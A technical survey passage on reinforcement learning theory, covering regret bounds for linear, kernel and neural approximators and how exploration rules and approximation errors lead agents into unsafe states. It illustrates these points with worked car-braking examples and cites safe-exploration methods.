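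Many machines do not meet that assumption. Suppose two cars brake equally hard from the same place, one of them 1 m/s faster. After a second it is still 1 m/s faster and is also 1 m closer to the wall. If we measure the difference between the cars by adding the gap in metres to the gap in metres per second, it has doubled from 1 to 2, so $L_p$ is at least 2. Yet after ten seconds the difference is only 11, not $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, because the gap in speed stays the same. The exponential bound has to cover the worst task with a given constant, and the car is far from the worst. A pole balanced upright on a hand is closer to the worst case. If the pole is a metre long with its weight at the top, a small tilt doubles about every 0.2 seconds unless the hand moves.

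### Linear models

A linear approximator estimates an action value as a weighted sum of $p$ features, which are numbers that the designer computes from the state and action:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_p\phi_p(s,a)$$

The agent learns only the weights $\theta$. For the car, useful features might include the distance, the speed and the square of the speed, since stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed. A grid is the special case with one feature per cell, which equals 1 inside the cell and 0 elsewhere.

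The usual assumption is that the task is a linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. Every visit to any state then helps the agent estimate the same $p$ weights. Long and colleagues report a regret of order $\sqrt{p^2H^3K}$ for such tasks, an expression in which the number of state variables does not appear. Ignoring $H$ and the constants, an average loss of 0.1 takes $10^4$ episodes with ten features, compared with $10^{12}$ for a Lipschitz task with ten state variables. But someone has to supply the right features, which Maran and colleagues consider unreasonable to assume for continuous tasks in general.

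If the best action also beats every worse one by at least a gap $\Delta$ in every state, regret in a linear task grows only with the logarithm of $K$. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that regret must grow at least as fast as $pH^3\log K/\Delta$, and gives an algorithm whose regret is within a factor of about $p$ of this bound. From a million episodes to $10^{12}$, $\log K$ only doubles, while $\sqrt{K}$ grows a thousandfold. However, a fixed gap is a strong assumption for a continuous task. If action values change continuously with the state, braking and coasting must be equally good somewhere between a state where braking is best and one where coasting is best, and the gap near that point is tiny. A fixed gap is possible only if the same action is best everywhere or the values jump.

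The eluder dimension is a more general measure of how much an assumption helps. For a set of functions, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the earlier values never determine the next one to within a chosen precision. Two points determine a straight line, for example, so a third measurement adds no information. The eluder dimension is of order $p$ for linear functions of $p$ features and of order $p^2$ for quadratic functions, while for a table it can be as large as the number of entries. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) proves that regret depends on this dimension, and on a related measure of the size of the set of functions, instead of on the number of states. For a system with $n$ state variables, linear motion and quadratic costs, a standard model in control engineering, the bound grows as $n^2\sqrt{N}$ over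 $N$ steps.

### Smooth transitions and local linearity

The eluder dimension of Lipschitz functions at precision $\varepsilon$ can be large, growing as $(1/\varepsilon)^d$, like the number of cells in a grid. If the function is smoother, the agent can use fewer, larger cells. In a cell of width $w$, a polynomial can match a function that has $\nu$ derivatives with an error of order $w^\nu$, whereas a constant has an error of order $w$. With three derivatives and cells 0.1 wide, the error is about 0.001 instead of 0.1.

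Maran and colleagues first tested two sets of polynomial features, both covering the whole state-action space, on two simulated control tasks with 20 steps per episode. One set used ordinary powers and products of the variables. The other used Legendre polynomials, which are combinations of the same terms chosen so that they do not overlap. Both sets can express exactly the same functions, but in 500 episodes the agents with ordinary polynomials learned almost nothing, while those with Legendre polynomials found good policies. An agent may therefore fail to find a solution that its approximator can represent.

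In *Local Linearity*, Maran and colleagues fit a separate polynomial in each cell. They assume that one step of the task turns any bounded value function, even one with jumps, into a smooth one. Randomness in the motion can have this effect, because the expected value is then an average over many neighbouring next states. A car with perfectly predictable brakes does not qualify, since a jump in the value of the next state passes straight through to the present one. In return, steepness no longer builds up from step to step, and the exponential cost in the horizon disappears. The regret is of order

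$$K^{\frac{\nu+2d}{2\nu+2d}}$$

which approaches $\sqrt{K}$ for very smooth tasks. For $d = 10$ and $\nu = 10$, the exponent is 3/4, and an average loss of 0.1 would seem to take only $10^4$ episodes. But this leaves out a factor in the bound equal to the number of polynomial coefficients per cell, which is 92,378 in this case. With it, the guarantee requires about $7 \times 10^{23}$ episodes. Maran and colleagues argue that some such factor is unavoidable, because even continuous bandit problems become unlearnable if the dimension grows as fast as the logarithm of $K$.

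### Kernels

A kernel measures the similarity between any two state-action pairs. A kernel approximator estimates the value of a new pair as a weighted sum of its similarities to pairs the agent has visited. The guarantees assume that the true rewards and transition densities are also weighted sums of similarities, or limits of such sums, with a known bound on a norm that measures how large and irregular they are. The common Matérn kernels have a parameter $\nu$ that sets the smoothness.

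Until recently nobody knew how fast regret has to grow under this assumption. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, settled the question for Matérn kernels and others like them. With $d_S$ state variables and $d_A$ action variables, the best possible exponent of $K$ is the larger of

$$e_A = \frac{\nu+d_A}{2\nu+d_A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad e_B = \frac{\nu+d_A+\frac{3}{2}d_S}{2\nu+d_A+2d_S}$$

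The table compares this exponent with others for a task the size of the car's (two state variables and one action variable), with $\nu = 1.5$, some randomness in the motion and all constants set to one.

| Result | Exponent of $K$ | Episodes for an average loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier kernel bound, from 2020 | 1 | no guarantee |
| Maran and colleagues, *Local Linearity* | 0.83 | 1,000,000 |
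| Lipschitz tasks in general | 0.80 | 100,000 |
| Rate for kernel bandits | 0.75 | 10,000 |
| Hu and Simchi-Levi | 0.69 | 1,600 |

Hu and Simchi-Levi, following *Local Linearity*, describe a gap in a 2023 paper's proof that an algorithm achieves the bandit rate in reinforcement learning. They say the proof controls the errors of the estimated values only within one cell, but the next state can lie in another. Long and colleagues still list the 2023 result. Hu and Simchi-Levi's own exponent is lower than the bandit rate's because an agent in a decision process chooses only its actions, while the transitions determine the states and, under the kernel assumption, spread them out.

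The exponent $e_B$ always lies between $e_A$ and 3/4. Since $e_A$ depends only on the action variables, a task with one action variable and $\nu = 1.5$ has an exponent below 3/4 however many state variables there are. The curse of dimensionality still affects the bound through its constants, because the bound grows with the norm of the transition density, which is at least as large as the density's highest value. If the next state varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of ten variables that run from 0 to 1, the density peaks at about a million.

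Gaussian processes treat the unknown function as a random draw from a distribution defined by a kernel, so each estimate comes with an error bar. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps under such a model, even if the state variables are unbounded. For one test task, the predicted exponent of regret growth falls from 9/10 for the roughest of three Matérn kernels to 13/18 for the smoothest.

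### When good features are not enough

The results for linear tasks assume that the transitions are linear in the features. It would be more convenient to assume only that the action values are, but Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this is not enough if the fit is good but imperfect. Suppose, for example, that an agent in a maze turns left or right 30 times, so there are about a billion possible endings, and only one of them pays a reward of 1. The designer represents each ending by its own unit vector of features. About 17,000 features are enough for a billion such vectors to be nearly perpendicular, with inner products between −0.1 and 0.1.

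If the weights are the vector of the rewarded ending, the linear formula gives exactly 1 for that ending and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other, where the true value is 0. The fit is therefore within 0.1 whichever ending is rewarded, but the agent cannot tell from the features which one it is. It has to try the endings one by one, which takes half a billion episodes on average. In general, Du and colleagues prove that an error of order $\sqrt{H/p}$ can make the number of episodes exponential in $H$, even if every action has one certain outcome and the agent knows all the transitions.

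*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) proved that a learner can need exponentially many samples even if $Q^*$ is exactly linear in the features. The proof used a task with exponentially many actions. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) extended the result to tasks where the number of actions grows only polynomially, but also showed that polynomially many samples are enough if the number of actions is fixed.

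These proofs allow the learner to use a simulator, but *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) presents a task that is hard only for an online agent. $Q^*$ is exactly linear, and the best action beats the others by a fixed gap. One of exponentially many actions is special, and the agent does not know which. Every other action ends the useful part of the episode with probability at least 1/2. The agent can identify the special action only by taking it, or by surviving to the last step, where the rewards depend on it. With 30 steps, it survives at most about twice in a billion episodes. In a simulator, it could start at the last step and work out all the weights of $Q^*$ from a modest number of samples. A simulator can therefore exponentially reduce the experience an agent needs, as well as avoid real crashes.

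Even with enough data, an agent may not be able to compute a good policy in reasonable time. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) proves that when the action values are linear for a restricted set of policies, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard. No algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

More recent results are better for tasks in which every action has one certain outcome. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) assumes that if the values at the next step are linear in the features, then so are the values one step earlier. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) assumes instead that the action values of every policy are linear. Both give algorithms that need only a moderate amount of data and computing time. *Frozen Policy Iteration* also notes that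 adding a feature can make the first assumption false, so a designer who is unsure which features matter cannot just include them all.

### Neural networks

A neural network learns its features instead of having them chosen in advance. The designer in effect assumes that training will find features that carry over from visited states to new ones. Some of the theory above applies to special cases of neural networks. Hu and Simchi-Levi mention that very wide networks behave much like kernel methods. Maran and colleagues note that a network built from smooth units, such as the hyperbolic tangent, gives infinitely smooth features, while the popular ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gives features that are only Lipschitz.

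The hardness results also apply to neural networks because, as Du and colleagues point out, networks can represent every linear function, so any lower bound for linear approximators holds for them too. These results describe worst cases, and networks often learn tasks without a theorem that guarantees success, although Du and colleagues mention that an early network-based version of Q-learning needed millions of samples for some Atari games. Osband and Van Roy calculate the eluder dimension for tables, linear functions and a few close relatives, but not for neural networks. A trained network gives the agent an estimate for every state, including states far from any it has visited, but usually without a guaranteed limit on the error.

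## How do exploration rules lead an agent into unsafe states?

An agent whose estimates may be wrong has to try actions that don't look best, and its exploration rule determines which ones and how often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that common rules either pick actions at random or treat untried ones optimistically, and that neither approach is designed to avoid danger. An agent that acts at random can reach unsafe states by accident, even after it has learned which action is safe. An optimistic rule leads the agent to seek out a dangerous state because it has not been there yet, and to stop once it has learned what happens there.

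### Random actions

The simplest rule is ε-greedy. With probability ε, the agent picks uniformly at random from all its actions, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated value. The random action could damage the agent or others unless something checks it first (*Don't do it*, 2022).

The car from the earlier example needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. Suppose it is 10.5 m from the wall, so it has 0.5 m to spare, and every 0.1 s it either brakes fully or coasts. Braking leaves the spare distance unchanged, while coasting at speed $v$ uses up $0.1v$ metres of it. Each braking step takes 0.5 m/s off the speed, so after $k$ braking steps a coasting step costs

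$$0.1\,(10 - 0.5k) = 1 - 0.05k \ \text{metres}$$

This is more than 0.5 m for $k = 0$ to 9, so coasting for even one of the first ten steps makes a crash unavoidable. Coasting at the eleventh step uses exactly 0.5 m, and the car stops just touching the wall.

Suppose the agent has finished learning and its greedy policy, to brake at every step, is perfect here. With ε = 0.1, it still coasts with probability 0.05 per step. The chance that it brakes at all of the first ten steps is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so at least 40% of approaches end in a crash. Coasting two or more times later on can also use up the margin, which raises the total to about 44%. Better estimates would not help, because random actions don't depend on them. To cut the risk at the first ten steps to 1%, the designer must set ε to about 0.002, but the agent then explores just as rarely on an empty road.

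In Boltzmann exploration, the agent picks each action with a probability that depends on its estimate of the action's value, $Q(s,a)$. The probability is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. If braking is worth 10, coasting −10 and $\tau = 5$, the agent coasts with probability 0.018 per step and crashes in at least 17% of approaches. A larger gap in value makes crashes rarer, but only after the agent has learned that the gap exists.

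### Noise on continuous actions

When actions are continuous, such as a braking force, the agent usually adds Gaussian noise to the action that its policy recommends. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\mu(s_t)$ is the recommended action and the agent draws new noise at every step. This sounds gentler than a random action, since most of the noise is small and some of it cancels out. But it cancels only if the action has room to move both ways. Suppose the policy recommends full braking at 5 m/s², and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The brakes cannot deliver more than 5, so half of the draws change nothing and the other half weaken the braking. The average deceleration falls to about 4.6 m/s², the car needs about 10.9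 m to stop, and from 10.5 m most approaches end in a crash.

Noise can also do damage without leading to any particular bad state. Raffin and colleagues tried it on a robot neck moved by four tendons and had to stop the experiment early because rapid command changes were damaging the tendons and would have broken them. They then replaced the noise with a perturbation that depends on the state and changes only occasionally, and trained the real robot for two hours.

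Smoother noise carries the agent further, which creates its own risk. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone for 100 episodes. The gripper got an average of 24.5 cm from its starting point with independent noise and 61.4 cm with "red" noise, which drifts slowly. Red noise also reduced the jerkiness of the commands 19-fold. They recommend schedules that fade towards red noise, partly because jerky commands wear out hardware, but warn that correlated noise can drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace.

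Suppose the car starts 13 m from the wall, with 3 m to spare. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 now crashes in only about 0.3% of approaches, because it must coast for at least four steps to use up the margin. If the agent instead makes an ε-greedy choice once per second and keeps to it for that second, the share of random actions is the same, but coasting in either of the first two seconds makes a crash unavoidable. The crash rate is then $1 - 0.95^2$, or nearly 10%. More generally, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a bad policy followed coherently may do more harm than random actions.

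The amount of noise in an agent's actions determines both how dangerous exploration is and how likely the agent is to find something new. García and Fernández add noise to a policy that is already safe. In their example, a robot that follows the policy without noise never falls off a cliff but also never finds a better route.

### Optimism about the unknown

An optimistic agent can explore without random actions. In *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent starts with a model in which every action in every state gives the highest possible reward, and it follows the best policy for this model. Once it has tried an action in a state a set number of times, $m$, it replaces the optimistic entry with what it observed. The agent therefore either earns close to the best possible reward or reaches a state where it can learn something.

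In the car, this makes the agent coast deliberately if stopping safely earns less than the maximum reward. The agent has never coasted at 10.5 metres, so it assigns coasting there the highest possible value, tries it and crashes. After $m$ crashes it brakes there instead and reaches the next step, where it has not tried coasting either. The braking path has ten such steps and each crash tests only one of them, so the agent crashes at least $10m$ times, which is 50 for $m = 5$. The ε-greedy agent passes 50 crashes after about 115 approaches and keeps crashing, whereas the optimistic agent eventually stops crashing. However, the proof uses a far larger $m$, which grows with the cube of the number of states and can easily exceed a trillion for 100 states.

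Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss a very similar case, in which every action except the right one leads to a state of very low value. They write that no learner without prior knowledge can be expected to guess the right action immediately. They conclude that an agent can learn to behave well only in states it can visit often enough, and that their results are mainly of interest when the agent can reach every state from every other state.

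Optimistic exploration is not always more dangerous than acting at random. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) ran three standard learners on two small tasks, a grid of islands with dangerous cells between them and a platform game in which a jump off the edge dooms the agent. MBIE, an optimistic method, keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities for each action and plans with the most favourable ones.

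| Exploration rule | Unsafe states met, islands | Unsafe states met, platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |

R-max tries every action, including dangerous ones that lead to nothing useful. MBIE explores only where the goal could plausibly be, so it visits far fewer unsafe states, but still dozens.

Rewarding an agent for visiting unfamiliar states can also reduce how much it explores, if it enters a state it cannot leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and it earned a bonus for seeing new terrain. The rover soon drove into a crater and got stuck. When they required a 98% chance of being able to return to the start, the rover gathered more than twice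 as much information about the terrain, because it stayed mobile.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling falls between rules that lead an agent into unsafe states by accident and rules that attract it to them. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the task. At the start of each episode, it draws one model and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013, *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*). *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) calls this "stochastically" optimistic, because the agent acts on a random plausible model, whereas an optimistic agent would act on the most favourable one.

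Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 10 m/s and earns more reward the later it brakes. The agent driving it believes that the brakes give 4, 5 or 6 m/s², each with probability 1/3, and the true figure is 5. Under Thompson sampling, the agent draws one of these values at random and plans as if it were correct. If it draws 6, it starts braking 8.3 m from the wall and hits it at about 4 m/s. By the time it can detect that the brakes are weaker than expected, it is too late to stop. The agent therefore crashes on its first approach with probability 1/3, which is the probability it assigned to 6 m/s². An optimistic agent would always plan with 6, so it would be certain to crash on its first approach. An agent that knows from the start that its brakes give no more than 5 m/s² avoids this risk under either rule.

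*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends Thompson sampling to tasks without separate episodes. The agent follows each sampled model for long enough to cover most of the discounted future, so it commits to each mistake for just as long. The proof that regret grows more slowly than time requires that the agent be able to recover from its mistakes.

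### Bonuses for novelty

In large tasks, designers often add a novelty bonus to the reward. If the agent can count its visits, a common bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state it has visited $n$ times. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) instead train a neural network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The bonus is the prediction error, which tends to be high in unfamiliar situations.

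In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus raised the average score from 2,497 to 8,152. The bonus also spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often interacted with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that this may be because dangerous states are hard to reach and stay in, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and stay novel.

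They also let the novelty bonuses continue past "game over", because an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies might become too cautious. In their experiments, this made the agent bolder, and it explored more rooms. The reasoning is sound for a game, where an agent that dies loses only the time it takes to play back to the same point, but it does not apply to a real car.

A bonus can even outweigh a danger the agent already knows about. Suppose coasting earns a bonus of $10/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$-th try, each crash carries a penalty of 1, and braking no longer earns a bonus. The agent then gains by crashing until $n$ reaches 100.

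### Why a low reward does not prevent the first crash

A learner that starts without a model learns about a penalty only by receiving it. Until the first crash, the values in its table are the same whether the penalty for a crash is 1 or a million.

In plain Q-learning, the agent learns little from its first crash. If the car coasts once at 10.5 m and then brakes at every step, it hits the wall during the sixteenth braking step. The penalty changes only the entry for that last step, when the car can no longer avoid the wall. Each later crash can carry the penalty back by at most one step, so it takes at least 17 crashes to change the entry for the coasting step. An agent that stores its experience and replays it backwards learns faster, but that experience must still include a crash.

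Roderick and colleagues tell the agent the rewards in advance, but it still has to learn which actions will lead it into unsafe states. The designer could also start every entry in the table at a very low value. Both actions then look equally bad, so the agent has no reason to prefer braking on its first approach. If it happens to brake and nothing goes wrong, it will keep braking, but for the same reason it will also brake on an empty road.

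### What endless exploration implies

The convergence results for Q-learning require the agent to try every action infinitely many times in every state that keeps recurring. If the agent meets this condition by exploring at random, one can use the second Borel–Cantelli lemma to work out how often it takes a dangerous action. By this lemma, if independent events have probabilities that add up to infinity, then infinitely many of them happen with probability 1.

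An agent's choices are not independent, because each depends on what it has learned so far, but a weaker condition is enough. Suppose that, whatever has happened before, the agent takes the dangerous action on its $n$-th visit to the state with probability at least $q_n$. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives

$$\Pr(\text{no try from visit } N \text{ to visit } M) \;\le\; \prod_{n=N}^{M} (1-q_n) \;\le\; \exp\Big(-\sum_{n=N}^{M} q_n\Big)$$

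where the last step uses $1-q \le e^{-q}$. If the $q_n$ add up to infinity, the right-hand side tends to zero as $M$ grows, for every starting point $N$. However many times the agent has already taken the dangerous action, it will therefore take it again. For ε-greedy choice, $q_n$ is the rate of random actions on that visit divided by the number of actions.

The argument assumes that the car keeps returning to the same state, so someone has to repair it after each crash. Without repairs, the car crashes only once, but that crash still happens with probability 1 if the car would otherwise keep returning to that state.

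These crashes can become very rare. Under the earlier schedule, the agent acts randomly with probability $0.9/n$ on the $n$-th visit, so it coasts with probability $0.45/n$. Across the ten critical steps, it crashes about 65 times on average in the first million approaches and about ten more times in the next nine million.

Roderick and colleagues similarly conclude that if a safety guarantee holds only with high probability at each step, an agent that runs forever will take a dangerous action with probability 1. This is right if the chance of a dangerous action stays above some fixed level, or falls as slowly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the step number. If the chance falls fast enough that its sum over all steps is finite, the agent may never take a dangerous action.

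With a rate of $0.9/n^2$, for example, the sum is finite and the crashes stop after about seven on average. But the agent may stop learning too. At any given state, there is a 41% chance that it never randomly chooses to coast, so an agent that wrongly prefers braking on an empty road may never find out that coasting is better. A still lower rate reduces crashes further but makes learning even less likely. To keep the chance of ever crashing at the ten critical steps to about 1%, the agent's chance of ever coasting at each of them must be only about 0.1%. If the same schedule applies everywhere, its chance of ever trying a useful action at random is just as small.

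The difficulty comes from treating all actions alike. If the designers know that coasting is fatal at those ten steps, they can remove it there and let the agent explore everything else forever. This doesn't change the best policy, which never coasts at those steps. *Don't do it* proposes a version of ε-greedy choice in which the agent picks at random only among actions that a set of safety rules allows. Without such knowledge, the prospects for any exploration rule are bleak, according to the theorems in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020).

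### An early formulation

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) call a transition "fatal" if its reward is below a set threshold, and they call a doomed state "supercritical". A state is "critical" if it is not doomed but at least one action there is fatal or may lead to a doomed state. All other states are safe. At 10 m/s, the car is doomed at less than 10 m from the wall, critical from 10 m to just under 11 m, and safe at 11 m or more.

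They conclude that random, ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration are all unsafe, because a random choice in a critical state can be the wrong one. A task is safely explorable, in their account, only under two conditions:

1. A safe policy exists. From every critical state it leads back to a safe state in finitely many steps without a fatal transition, and in safe states it takes only safe actions.
2. Exploration starts in a safe state.

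These conditions make safe exploration possible, but the agent also has to find the safe actions. Hans and colleagues add a function that estimates how safe an action is, and a backup policy that takes over when the agent reaches an unknown state.

One test of the method used a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and strong humming damages the turbine. At each step the controller can change the fuel level $f$ by 0.05 or keep it, and the humming $h$ is then multiplied by $2f$, though it never falls below $f/5$. The reward is $4f^2 - ((h - f/5)/5)^2$, and a reward below −1 counts as fatal.

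Their equations show that the current reward is a poor guide to danger. At $f = 0.9$ and $h = 0.8$ the reward is 3.2, almost three times the best policy's long-run average of 1.17. But the turbine can no longer be saved, because even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the humming grows to 7.8 by the seventh step and the reward falls to about −1.2.

In both of their experiments, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition, and the policies computed from the data earned between 97% and 100% of the best possible average reward. Both agents started with prior knowledge: one used a backup policy written by the designers, and the other learned its backup policy from 324 transitions supplied by a teacher. Moldovan and Abbeel object that the method assesses safety using the best estimate of the transitions and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate.

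## How do the errors of function approximators hide danger?

Even when an agent takes the action that looks best instead of exploring, it can reach an unsafe state if its function approximator underestimates the danger. The approximator may extrapolate badly from its data. When the agent compares many actions, it may pick one whose estimate is too favourable. New training may erase what the agent had learned about an old danger, or repeated updates may make an error grow without limit. Of these errors, only those that underestimate danger cause crashes. An agent that overestimates a car's stopping distance just brakes early.

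### Beyond the data

Suppose the agent in the car brakes from 2, 4 and 6 m/s and measures stopping distances of 0.4, 1.6 and 3.6 m. It fits a straight line to these points by least squares:

$$\hat d(v) = 0.8\,v - 1.33$$

The line is off by at most 0.27 m at the three speeds. Between 2 and 6 m/s it never underestimates the braking distance by more than about 0.13 m, so a margin of 0.15 m would keep the car safe at those speeds. At 10 m/s the line predicts 6.7 m, but the true distance is 10 m. A car at that speed that starts braking 7 m from the wall, apparently with 0.3 m to spare, hits it at about 5.5 m/s.

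A closer fit does not necessarily help. A parabola through all three points gives exactly 10 m if the measurements are perfect. But if the agent measures 1.7 m at 4 m/s instead of 1.6 m, the parabola turns that 0.1 m overestimate into a 0.8 m underestimate and predicts 9.2 m. A car that starts braking 9.2 m from the wall hits it at 2.8 m/s. If the designers know that stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed, the agent has only one number to fit, and it predicts 10.1 m even with the faulty measurement.

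A neural network made of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its predictions continue in a straight line far enough from its training data. Stopping distance keeps curving upwards as speed increases, so above some speed the network must underestimate it.

In some tasks, the agent's mistakes also lead it to states less like those it trained on. Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, studied a server that chooses which of two queues of jobs to serve. If it serves an empty queue, the other tends to grow, and nothing limits its length. A network trained on queues of 10 jobs may have to choose for queues of 10,000. Its estimates for those queues are poor, so it makes more mistakes and the queues grow further. They tested a standard deep learning algorithm that started with a random policy and could never reset the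 system. About 40% of its actions served an empty queue.

Pavse and colleagues also blame random arrivals, which make it hard to tell a good action from a bad one. They add a penalty whenever the queues grow and give the network the logarithms of the queue lengths, so that 10 and 10,000 become about 2.4 and 9.2. In the simplest task, the penalty alone kept the total number of waiting jobs at or below 20 for 95% of the time. In a harder task, logarithms without the penalty did not stabilize the queues, so poor extrapolation was not the only problem.

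### The search for the best action

An agent that chooses the action it estimates to be least dangerous tends to underestimate that action's danger. Suppose each of ten actions has a 20% chance of causing a crash, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 5%, but the action the agent chooses still has a 20% chance of causing a crash.

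A safety threshold has the same weakness. If the agent rejects every action with an estimate above 5%, each of these actions passes only 7% of the time. But at least one of ten passes half the time, and at least one of a hundred almost always passes. In a real network, similar actions usually have similar errors, so a search finds fewer mistakes than calculated here.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe this effect for agents that learn a cost as well as a reward. If $Q_C(s,a)$ is the true expected cost of an action and $\epsilon_a$ is an error with mean zero, then

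$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \big(Q_C(s,a) + \epsilon_a\big)\big] \le \min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

Learning then spreads the error, because the agent uses the minimum in one state to update its estimate for the previous state. If every step adds an underestimate of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total approaches 0.99, which almost cancels a crash that counts as 1. With rewards, the maximum in Q-learning makes estimates too high instead.

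Gao and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by comparing the cost estimates of two established methods for learning under a cost limit with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low in several simulated tasks. Their own method stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds a cost to any state that resembles them, and it exceeded the limit far less often than earlier methods while earning a similar reward. Adding a constant to every estimate worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

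In these results, the agent could visit unsafe states without causing a violation, because a violation here means an average total cost above a limit, which was 25 in most of the tests. The agent also fills the memory with its own unsafe visits, although Gao and colleagues suggest that existing datasets could supply the examples when such visits are too expensive.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in cost estimates are more serious than errors in reward estimates. An agent can choose well with inaccurate reward estimates if they rank the actions correctly. Cost estimates also have to be the right size, because the agent compares them with a fixed limit. If the limit is 5% and the true risks of two actions are 10% and 20%, estimates of 2% and 4% rank the actions correctly, but the agent would wrongly accept both as safe.

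### Forgetting old dangers

In a table, an update to one entry leaves the others unchanged. The parameters of a network affect its estimates in many states at once, so training on new data can change what it predicts about old ones. The straight-line fit shows this on a small scale. If the car now drives slowly for a while and the agent refits its line only to stops from 1, 2 and 3 m/s, the result is

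$$\hat d(v) = 0.4\,v - 0.33$$

The new line is accurate to within 0.07 m at the new speeds. At 6 m/s, though, its predicted stopping distance is 2.1 m, down from 3.5 m, while the true distance is still 3.6 m. If the agent relies on the new line at 6 m/s, it brakes too late and hits the wall at about 3.9 m/s, even though it had already learned to stop from 6 m/s.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, argue that an agent that uses a neural network can get trapped in a cycle. It crashes, learns to avoid crashing, and then collects almost no data about crashes. As crashes disappear from the training data, the network forgets them, and the policy can drift back to crashing. The researchers compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians periodically to remember to avoid them.

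Storing old experience delays the problem. If the agent trains on its latest million steps, each crash drops out of its data after a million more steps. If it keeps everything, 1,000 crashes in the first 100,000 steps start as 1% of the data but make up only 0.01% after ten million steps. A training batch of 32 random steps then includes a crash about once in 300 batches.

Lipton and colleagues tested this with a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning. In their Adventure Seeker task, a player on a hill moves left or right by 0.01 per turn, plus some random noise, and earns more reward the higher it stands. The position runs from 0 to 1, and a player who goes past either end falls off. A player can do well with a simple policy of going left above a certain height and right below it. The network soon learned to avoid falling, but with more training it began always going right.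 In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the network settled into a constant rate of failures.

Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", adds a second network that estimates the probability $F(s)$ of a catastrophe within the next $k$ steps. After each catastrophe, the agent permanently stores the states just before it as dangerous, and it stores earlier states as safe. The second network trains on equal numbers of both, so dangerous states stay in its data however rare they become. The Q-network then learns from a reduced target:

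$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

With $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 40$, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. Agents with intrinsic fear also did far better in Cart-Pole and scored higher in the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as agents without intrinsic fear.

The method still has to learn from catastrophes, and it also depends on $k$. If $k$ is too small, the penalty applies only in states where catastrophe is already unavoidable. This happened in some Cart-Pole runs when the second network predicted catastrophe only five moves ahead.

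Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability that the best policy is in a danger zone and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss could be as much as 0.4. A second theorem allows for errors in the fear network. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of states it misclassifies after $N$ samples is at most

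$$3200\,\frac{D + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

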